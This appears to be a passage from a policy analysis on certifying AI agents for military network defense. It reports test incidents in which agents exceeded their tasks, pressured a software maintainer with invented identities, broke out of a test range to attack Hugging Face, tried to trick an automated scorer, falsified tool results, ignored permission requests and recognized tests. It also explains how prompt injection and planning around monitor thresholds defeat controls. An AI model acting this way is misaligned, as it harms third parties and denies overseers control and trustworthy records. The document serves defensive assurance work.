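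"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" finds that the highest probabilities of a harmful response grow in a regular way as the number of inputs grows. If only one input in n has a probability above p, then −ln p falls by roughly the same factor each time n increases tenfold. The paper fits this pattern to the ten most dangerous inputs in the test set and extends it to larger numbers of inputs.

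For example, suppose the worst one in 100 alerts have at least a 0.1 percent chance of making the agent isolate the wrong computer, and the worst one in 1,000 have at least a 1 percent chance. If p is that minimum chance, −ln p has fallen by a third. If it falls by another third at each tenfold step, the worst one in 10,000 will have at least about a 5 percent chance, and the worst one in 100,000 at least about 13 percent. An official could conclude that serious failures are likely at scale even if laboratory tests never produced one.

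The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the method underestimated this risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. The forecasts were also fairly accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off.

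A factor of ten is a wide margin, the difference between a failure every ten days and one every hundred. In most of the experiments, the researchers could also compute the probability of a particular answer directly, without repeated runs. An agent reaches a decision after many steps, so a laboratory would probably have to repeat each alert many times to estimate the probability of a given decision. Repeating 1,000 alerts 100 times each would take 100,000 runs.

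More importantly, the forecasts assume that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study adversaries who adapt, as real ones may. Their method can therefore estimate how a risk grows as the number of ordinary alerts rises from 1,000 to 100,000, but it cannot estimate the risk once an intruder starts writing the alerts.

### Repeated trials

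Researchers now also run agents several times on each task. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* discusses this practice as a basis for approving agents. A common measure is pass<sup>k</sup>, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts. Pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, is usually higher. If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass<sup>k</sup> is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts.

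*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on eight of ten attempts. Its pass<sup>8</sup> is 1/45, or 2.2 percent, while its pass@8 is 100 percent. Such estimates are rough with few attempts, because if the agent's true success rate were exactly 80 percent, it would succeed eight times in a row about 17 percent of the time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and uses twelve measures to assess them. The researchers ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, but did not test attacks. The models generally coped well when tools failed, but rewording the instructions affected some of them considerably. Overall reliability improved only slightly across two years of releases, the latest from 2026. The researchers kept safety out of the overall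 score because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaved well 99 percent of the time.

Five clean runs on one task rule out only failure rates above 45 percent for that task, so these trials cannot support a claim about rare failures. They are much better at exposing unreliable agents, which an official can turn down without 30,000 runs. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents must decide whether to go ahead with an analysis, divert or stop. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts at a task, and the best agent did so on only 11 percent of the tasks.

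Repeated trials can also compare an agent with its replacement, if the difference is large. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tested a statistical method for certifying the best of several actions, using artificial data with known answers. With a margin of 0.40, 128 trials per action were enough to certify the best one in 97.9 percent of cases, but with a margin of 0.06, even 512 were enough in fewer than 0.1 percent. A unit that updates its model every few months may therefore be unable to show that a new version is slightly better or worse before the next one arrives.

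*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum result for each measure before the runs begin and reporting the measures separately. For the host-isolation agent, one measure might be the share of runs in which it leaves essential computers connected, and another the number of times it attempts a forbidden action that its permissions block. Setting the minimums beforehand would at least require the unit and the authorizing official to agree on how often the agent may be wrong.

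## Do agents behave in use as they did under test?

A measured failure rate helps an official only if the agent behaves on the live network as it did in the laboratory. This is a small concern for the intrusion prevention appliance, but the host-isolation agent reads whatever its tools return, and some of that might reveal that it is in a laboratory, such as computers named "host-01" to "host-20", logs that begin that morning, or users who never forget a password. In service it may also meet attacks that no tester thought of and find ways of reaching its goal that the test network did not offer. Developers and government testers published a good deal of evidence about such differences in 2026, although most of it comes from tests of hacking skill rather than network defense.

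### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its current task is a test. Researchers usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they act, and calculating the share of runs in which that reasoning mentions a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that this share rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in one experimental training run.

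Later models have reached higher figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model the company released in September, includes results from Apollo. At a very high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. Apollo designed its six test environments to bring out deception and sabotage, so they may have looked more artificial than ordinary work.

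OpenAI also tested Astra on ordinary work, using 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's records. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra produce the ending while another language model imitated the tools' replies. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 percent in the original records, which came from several models. OpenAI then asked a judge model which ending in each pair was real. The judge picked Astra's simulated ending 42.6 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean that it could not tell them apart. If a replay of real work contains some signs that it is a replay, a network that a laboratory invented for the host-isolation agent would probably contain more.

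Astra behaved better than Sol in this simulation. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings for serious misconduct, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, and 73 of Sol's. Astra's more frequent remarks about being tested do not seem to explain the difference. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer across all tasks.

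The check cannot detect awareness that a model never writes down. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misconduct than Sol's, and that Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. A low count of runs that mention a test could therefore mean that the model rarely recognizes tests, or that it often recognizes them without writing that down.

Test awareness can also make an agent behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in its contribution to the system card that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. The host-isolation agent could make the same mistake on the live network. If it believed the fuel computer was part of an exercise, it might cut the computer off to finish the exercise.

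Evaluation awareness lowers the value of a good result, even though it is not evidence that a model is pretending. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra's 10,000 runs are plenty by the sample-size arithmetic for rare failures. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given the high awareness and the three days it had for testing. Part of its doubt was whether the runs resembled real use, which another 10,000 runs of the same kind would not have resolved.

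### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

An intruder can attempt prompt injection by planting instructions in anything the agent reads, such as an account name, a file or a program's output. If the agent follows them, the intruder has hijacked it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured this in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* is now mainly of historical interest because the model it tested, an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date. The agent worked on simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, and some of the data it read contained instructions for a malicious task. The strongest attack already known hijacked it in 11 percent of cases. Red teamers from CAISI and AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded in 81 percent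 of cases on other office tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the red teamers had not designed them for those.

The 11 percent figure was accurate, and the model did resist the old attacks much better than the previous version. But the figure was little help in predicting how the model would respond to the next attack. A firewall's signature check treats all improperly signed updates the same way. Language models have no known mechanism that does this for malicious inputs, so resistance to one wording is weak evidence of resistance to another.

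Training can widen this gap. Developers train their models to resist known attacks, which raises scores on those attacks whether or not the models become equally resistant to new ones. OpenAI has dropped two of its older sets of prompt injection tests because recent models score nearly perfectly on them.

An average can also obscure large differences between tasks. CAISI looked at five malicious tasks separately and tried each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The average stayed lower because success rates varied widely by task. Attacks often got the agent to run a malicious script, for example, but rarely got it to steal a user's files and demand a ransom. An official would want the figure for the worst thing the host-isolation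 agent could do, such as disconnecting the fuel computer on an intruder's orders, rather than an average that included harmless log queries.

About a year later, the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger exercise, a public competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. With roughly 19,000 attempts per model, a single success would not make a model weak. Attack success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that had worked on resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A laboratory could therefore screen out weak agents quickly by using attacks that had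 worked on the most resistant models.

Astra's results show progress over Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from contests held earlier in 2026 and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The average across scenarios was 8.5 percent for Astra, or about one in twelve, and 27.0 percent for Sol. On OpenAI's own automated attacks, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attempts, compared with 96.23 percent for Sol. But Gray Swan used a fixed collection of existing attacks, so its figure is more comparable to CAISI's 11 percent than to its 81 percent.

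### Staying within the task

An agent can stray from its task even without an attacker's influence. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attack and defense. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs, and gave each agent a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. It also had the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous use, switched off to measure the models' full capabilities.

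AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
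|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, so they do not show that Mythos 5 leaves its task 21 percent of the time. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts and messages left on a public site. AISI had also made an error in the task prompt for a number of runs, which led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within its limits. The error does not explain every case, since in some other runs agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

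According to OpenAI's account of the tests, the prompt also did not say how the agents could use the internet, though it named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. Anthropic made a similar point in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, adding that the conditions did not represent any of its production models. This is a fair defense of the products the public can buy, but it is less reassuring to a military cyber unit, which might want some of the same filters off because they can interfere with legitimate defensive work.

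AISI then built a simulation of the same kind of situation, in which other language models supplied every reply and no real system was within reach. According to the system card, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they more explicitly ruled out using it. This small change to the instructions greatly reduced the attacks, but an official might still hesitate over a 0.4 percent rate for an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day. However, AISI had chosen situations that were likely to provoke the behavior, and a defensive agent would seldom face them.

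On September 28, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the victim will later install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own test of the same tendency had the opposite result. The company gave Astra and Sol extremely hard hacking tasks and placed a honeypot nearby, a tempting target that was not part of the assignment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. The two results would lead an official choosing between Astra and an earlier model to opposite decisions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, said in a comment quoted by Transformer that such sudden drops to nearly zero looked like "papering over specific problems rather than solving the underlying misaligned drives". OpenAI says that it did not train Astra on honeypots of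 this kind, but accepts that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

Evaluation awareness makes alarming results harder to interpret, as well as reassuring ones. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in them. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that it is in a simulation, the 12 percent figure is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on live networks. AISI was still running experiments to test whether this was the case.

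The same runs are relevant to requiring agents to ask permission, a safeguard that many officials would think of first. Astra often tried to get the user's permission (81 percent), but it sometimes went ahead (27 percent) when the only replies were automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the replies as automated. An agent instructed to wait for an analyst may therefore not always do so.

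### When the test range fails

AISI had given its agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment. In the Hugging Face incident the same month, the test environment failed. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

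OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. Many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to Sol.

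The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most already had the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. Because of this mistaken reasoning about the test, the agents kept attacking a real company for days with nothing to gain.

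Impossible tasks again played a large part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Defenders also get impossible orders, so the problem is not limited to badly built hacking tests. Sometimes nobody can both contain an intrusion and keep every essential service running, and few tests would show what the host-isolation agent does once it has tried everything it is allowed to do.

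The incident also affects how far a laboratory can trust its own records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified. Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious attempts at this, but could not rule out cleverer ones. When a laboratory tests the appliance, a separate packet sniffer records its output, so the appliance plays no part in recording the evidence. A laboratory testing an agent needs the same separation, and it probably needs to secure the range as though the agent might attack it.

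OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could not check this claim because their agreement with the company did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards.

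### Agents that kept to their task

Most agents in these tests did not behave this way. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs, including every run of five of the seven models. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents launched in OpenAI's July experiments used the message board, though many of the rest may never have come across it. Some agents that did find it refused to join in. One wrote "clearly unethical. We won't" after noting that others were breaking into Hugging Face.

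Ordinary safeguards also seem to make a large difference. OpenAI did not apply its usual product protections during the ExploitGym runs. It later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure in such a test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. This is the company's own figure, but it fits AISI's finding about explicit instructions.

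Tests closer to office work also gave milder results. OpenAI put its models into realistic email, messaging and sales software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Astra caused some unintended harm in 3.4 percent of these tasks and Sol in 18.8 percent. When the instructions also told the models when to stop and ask, the figures fell to 3.0 and 8.0 percent. Service disruption, the kind of harm most like cutting off the fuel computer, was rare for both models, at 1 percent or less in every set-up. Army Cyber Command reports that its agents have not strayed from their tasks.

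None of the incidents involved a military network under defense. The agents had orders to attack something, many of their tasks were impossible, and their usual filters were off. The host-isolation agent has a different job and five tools, so neither 12 percent nor 0.4 percent is a usable estimate of how often it would exceed its orders. The incidents are still evidence against the more general inference that agents which have kept to their task so far will continue to do so. AISI itself made that inference when it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It adds that in several of its cases human vigilance stopped the agent, and no technical barrier would have reliably done so.

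## Can limits on the agent's actions be certified instead of the agent?

An official who cannot predict an agent's choices can still limit their effects. A laboratory leaves the model uncertified and instead certifies a small fixed-function program that all of the agent's actions must pass through. For the host-isolation agent, this program would sit between the agent and the network equipment. The agent could send a request to isolate any computer, and the program would carry out or reject the request according to written rules.

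Certifying limits on an agent's actions is probably the strongest substitute for certifying the agent itself. A limit enforced by ordinary software still holds when an intruder has hijacked the model, or when the model treats a real situation as an exercise. The approach combines an idea from access control with one from aviation.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some could write their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the conclusions of a panel that assumed some of these users would be malicious. Testers had broken into every system they were known to have attacked.

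The panel proposed to control what the users' programs could reach, whatever the programs tried to do. A reference monitor compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every attempt goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

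Certification depends on all three. If the mechanism is too large to check, nobody can know that it works in every case. Anderson's example of failure is GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to check.

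NIST's catalog of controls now includes the reference monitor, in nearly the same words. According to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, an online copy of the entry, NIST does not include it in the starting set for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an official who wanted one for an agent would probably have to ask for it.

A related principle, least privilege, dates from 1975. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes it as giving each user or program only the minimum access it needs for its task. Engineers usually apply the principle to limit damage, but for an agent it also produces assurance evidence. An official can learn what the agent might do from a list of its tools, and what it cannot do from a list of the permissions that a monitor enforces. If the agent has no means of writing to the fuel server, the official can conclude without testing the model that it cannot delete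 a file there.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS detected the impending crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run-time assurance, in which a verified mechanism watches an unverified controller and overrides it when necessary. The unverified controller in this case was the pilot, but it could also be a neural network.

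In a common design called the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally flies the aircraft, a simple safety controller can take over, and a decision module switches between them. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747. Simplex uses a different kind of controller as the backup because copies of a learned component are likely to share its faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes.

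The decision module has to switch to the safety controller early enough for it to keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but is no longer safe because the brakes cannot stop it in time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines recoverable states as those from which the safety controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. Before each short interval, the decision module checks whether the system would stay recoverable if the complex controller ran for that interval. If not, the safety controller takes over.

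Engineers have to verify only the simple parts, and they can change the complex controller without repeating that work. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, go further and replace advance verification of the backup controller with checks at run time. In one of their case studies, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* warns that the original Simplex guarantee no longer holds if an operating system crash also stops the safety controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with run-time assurance.

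Aviation has a standard for this, ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It was developed with drones in mind and presents run-time assurance as an alternative for functions that traditional methods cannot certify, including nondeterministic ones. Makers can later upgrade the uncertified function with few changes to the approval.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe two rules from the revision of the standard that would matter for an agent. First, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. Second, every condition in which the complex function operates must have a monitor that can detect its misbehavior and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designers must develop it or forbid operation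 in that condition.

### What would a network fall back to?

The second rule is hard to meet on a network. Auto GCAS can level the wings and climb, which is almost always better than hitting the ground. The host-isolation agent has no similarly safe action. Reconnecting every computer might let an intruder spread, and disconnecting them all would stop the fuel deliveries. Stopping the agent would leave its earlier mistakes in place.

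A monitor on a network also has less information than one on an aircraft. An aircraft's instruments measure its height and speed, and engineers can predict its movement over the next few seconds. No instrument shows which computers an intruder controls, and the intruder is trying to hide that control.

A cyber version would therefore have to limit the loss instead of guaranteeing a safe state. Each action would have to be small and reversible, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise, and the total loss would have to stay below what the commander could accept. This guarantee is weaker than the aviation one, because a needed computer will sometimes be unavailable, though only for a known length of time.

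### Five isolations an hour

Suppose the program in front of the host-isolation agent enforces three rules:

- The agent may begin at most five isolations in any 60 minutes.
- Each isolation ends after 20 minutes.
- The agent may not isolate any computer on a list of critical ones, which includes the fuel computer.

A host-minute is one computer cut off for one minute. If the agent can begin at most 5 isolations in any hour, each lasting at most 20 minutes, the isolations begun in that hour total at most 100 host-minutes. With k isolations of m minutes each, the limit is km, so an official could start from the loss the commander can tolerate and choose k and m to fit.

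This bound does not depend on what the model does. An agent that isolated the wrong computers all day would disrupt 2,400 host-minutes, or about 0.17 percent of the computer time on a base with 1,000 computers. By contrast, 29,956 test runs without a failure support only the claim that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, and only if its real tasks resemble the tests.

Small changes to the rules can weaken them. If the count restarted on the hour, the agent could isolate five computers at 1:59 and five more at 2:00, leaving ten offline together. Even under the existing rules, the agent could keep one computer offline for an hour by isolating it three times in a row, for 20 minutes each time. A fourth rule could require an analyst's approval to isolate the same computer twice in one day.

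The bound also counts only the computers that the agent isolates directly. If the agent isolated the server that checks passwords, people all over the base might be unable to log in, but the program would count one computer. Preventing such outages therefore depends largely on the list of critical computers, which someone has to keep up to date.

The bound also does not cover the harm an intruder causes. If an isolated workstation contains an intruder's tool, the intruder regains the connection after 20 minutes unless an analyst extends the isolation.

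### Testing the program

A laboratory could test these rules the way it would test a firewall's update mechanism. The program grants or refuses a request based on whether the computer is on the list and how many isolations the agent has begun in the past hour. The count ranges from zero to five, so there are only 12 cases, and the evaluator can try them all. Most of the remaining tests concern timing, names and ways to bypass the program.

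| What the evaluator does | Result needed to pass | Mistake the test would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Begins five isolations together, then requests another after 59 minutes and again after 61 | The program refuses the first request and grants the second | The count restarts on the hour |
| Sends 100 requests at the same instant from two copies of the agent | Exactly five isolations begin | Several requests use the same out-of-date count |
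| Requests the fuel computer by name, by address and by an alias | The program refuses all three | The list recognizes only one spelling |
| Restarts the program after five isolations | The program still refuses a sixth | The count disappears on restart |
| Switches the program off during an isolation | The isolation still ends after 20 minutes | A crash leaves a computer cut off |
| Uses the agent's account to change the list or the clock | The attempt fails | The agent can rewrite its own limits |
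| Uses the agent's account to contact the network equipment directly | The equipment refuses the connection | The agent can go around the program |

The evaluator can run these tests without the agent, since a short script can send the requests. The results also remain valid when the unit changes the model. They could support one claim in an assurance case, a structured argument that the agent is acceptable for a stated use. A technical community could probably write a Protection Profile for such a program, because every test has an agreed right answer.

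The program should run on a separate machine where the agent has no account. In the Hugging Face incident, agents compromised part of the infrastructure OpenAI was using for research, so a monitor on the agent's own machine might not stay intact for long.

A delay can also change which computer a request refers to. Suppose the agent asks to isolate a computer by its address, and an analyst takes ten minutes to approve. By then the network may have given that address to a different computer. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes rechecking the authorization immediately before the action takes effect. Koch's precedent is Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, where policy engines already check proposed changes against fixed rules before accepting them.

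### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

Schneider studied monitors that watch a single run of a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens.

The proof starts from the limits of such a monitor. It observes only the current run, so the rule must classify each run without reference to any other. It cannot observe future steps, so it must stop a run that has broken the rule, even if later steps might have brought it back into compliance. It can reject a run only after a finite number of steps, so every forbidden run must show a violation by some definite point. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

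"Never begin a sixth isolation within an hour" is a safety property. "Isolate every infected computer eventually" is not, because an agent that has done nothing so far could still isolate the right computers later. A monitor can therefore block certain actions, but it cannot make the agent do its job, which is to contain intrusions and keep essential services running. It can help with parts of keeping services running, but it cannot force the agent to contain an intrusion.

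Secrecy is also difficult to enforce, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only the actual run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program may not send any message after it has read a file. The monitor then needs to record only whether the program has read a file, but the rule also blocks harmless messages.

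A monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may go without a resource for more than a set number of seconds. The monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the program stops. The 20-minute limit is a rule of this kind, so the program in front of the agent must be able to reconnect a computer itself. Putting the timer in the network equipment would be safer still, because the equipment would end the isolation even if that program had crashed.

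### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. Suppose the base has two login servers that back each other up, so neither is on the critical list. The agent could isolate one and then the other, and nobody could log in. Ordinary permissions cannot prevent this, because they do not depend on what the agent has already done.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that do. Each rule is a fixed function of the agent's identity, its steps so far, the action it proposes and a shared record of what other agents have done. The function returns a number π between 0 and 1, the probability that the action would break the rule. Software then combines the results of all n rules:

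v = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − π<sub>n</sub>)

The software allows the action, pauses it (perhaps for a person's approval), or blocks it and ends the task, depending on v. A rule for the login servers would return 1 if the other server was already isolated and 0 otherwise. An ordinary permission is a special case of such a rule that ignores the earlier steps. An instruction in the prompt doesn't qualify as a rule of this kind because it enforces nothing.

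Small doubts can add up under this formula. If ten rules each return 0.05, v is about 0.40, which might be enough to block an action that no single rule would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody yet has enough data to turn the numbers into real probabilities. The software they describe comes from a company that two of them list as an affiliation, and it treats the numbers as severity ratings. They expect most useful rules to be simple yes-or-no checks, which a laboratory could test much more easily.

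Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, so it is not known how many tasks an agent would fail to complete under such rules. They point out that software that blocked every task would never violate a rule but would be useless. They recommend running new rules in a mode that only records what the rules would have done. An air base could apply the rules to a supervised agent's logs and count how many correct isolations each rule would have blocked.

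Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) restricts an agent in another way, to protect it from prompt injection. One model turns the user's request into a program before it receives any outside data. A second model, which has no tools, reads the data. Ordinary software tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before a tool can use it. An instruction hidden in a log entry therefore cannot add a step to the program. This design seems better suited to routine office work than to tracking an intruder, where the agent has to read the logs before it can decide where to look next.

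Other proposals give the layer more functions. *SARC* (2026) adds a queue for human decisions that accounts for how long each action remains reversible. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that act in the physical world, the layer also monitors for anomalies, interrupts the agent, starts recovery and handles human overrides. These functions may be useful, but a layer that performs them all could become too large to check completely, as GCOS III was. It would be more sensible to certify a small core that enforces the isolation limits and leave the other functions uncertified.

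Another advantage of the small core is that the limit of 100 host-minutes still holds if an agent plans around the rules, because it already allows for an agent that does as much damage as the rules permit. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan this way. In March 2026 they thought this reasonable for current agents, though fragile. Four months later, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company to learn how their scorer worked. An agent that knew the threshold for v might keep every step just below it.

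### The script tool

The limit fails completely if the agent keeps its "run a script" tool. A script could switch off the fuel computer's network card, and the program would not count this as an isolation. The firewall tool causes a similar problem, since a rule that blocks all of a computer's traffic has the same effect as isolating it. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if someone has identified every way to send one, including obscure ways deep inside the system. The laboratory would likewise have to identify every way the agent could cut off a computer.

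Anderson concluded in 1972 that the Air Force could secure a system that only answered queries, even on existing machines, as long as users could not do general programming with it. An agent with a shell, a command line that accepts any program, can do general programming. Kaptein and colleagues likewise say that their scheme assumes the agent cannot get outside the environment that the rules control, and that they have not proved this for agents that run code.

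The easiest solution to certify is to replace the script tool with several narrow ones. One could list the programs running on a computer, and another could fetch a log. Each would accept a computer's name and return text. This would have made little difference to the agent in the port scan example, because it wrote its script only to list running programs. But on another night, it might need a script nobody had foreseen.

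Another option is to let the agent run scripts in a sandbox that holds copies of the relevant data and has no connection to the live network. The agent could then analyze a suspicious file however it chose but could act on the result only through the program. Kaptein and colleagues also suggest a sandbox that intercepts each request a script makes to the operating system and submits it for checking, though they call connecting this sandbox to the rules an open engineering problem.

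### What the limits take away

Under these limits, the agent in the port-scan example could isolate the workstation for 20 minutes. It would no longer have the firewall tool, so it could not even restrict the fuel computer to traffic with the fuel depot, and could only call an analyst. The limits would prevent a needless interruption if the unfamiliar program was the IT department's scanner, but they would leave an intruder connected until the analyst arrived if it was an intruder's tool. The program in front of the agent would receive the same request in both cases, so it could not distinguish them.

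A designer could restore some of the lost flexibility with another narrow tool, such as one that applies a restriction prepared in advance for each critical computer. The fuel computer's restriction would allow traffic only to the depot. The laboratory could test the restriction beforehand, and the agent would decide only when to apply it. But someone would have to write a restriction for every critical computer, which is the kind of work the agent was supposed to save.

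The limits matter most during a large attack. If malicious software spread to 200 computers, the agent would need almost 40 hours to isolate each one once, and nearly all the isolations would have expired by then. An intruder who knew about the limit could set off false alarms on five computers and then attack a sixth.

An analyst could approve further isolations, but the approval would have to reach the program through a channel the agent cannot write to. In AISI's simulations, Astra sometimes went ahead when the only replies to its requests for permission were automated. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that a fleet of agents can produce more requests than people can properly review, and that reviewers under time pressure may approve them without much thought.

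Koch cites a survey of ways to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. None of the surveyed approaches combined reliable guarantees, scalability, rules that capture what people mean, and safety over a whole task. The isolation limit is reliable and scalable, but it does not establish whether an isolation is right.

Certifying limits instead of the agent may be acceptable for small, reversible actions. If someone loses 20 minutes when the agent wrongly isolates their computer, the official needs only enough evidence of the agent's judgement to believe that it will do more good than harm. But if the official wanted the agent to deal with the attack on 200 computers, the limit would have to be 200 isolations an hour. The bound on disruption would then be 4,000 host-minutes, and a mistaken agent could disconnect 200 computers at once, so the official would again need strong evidence about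 the model.

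## Can the model itself be inspected or proved safe?

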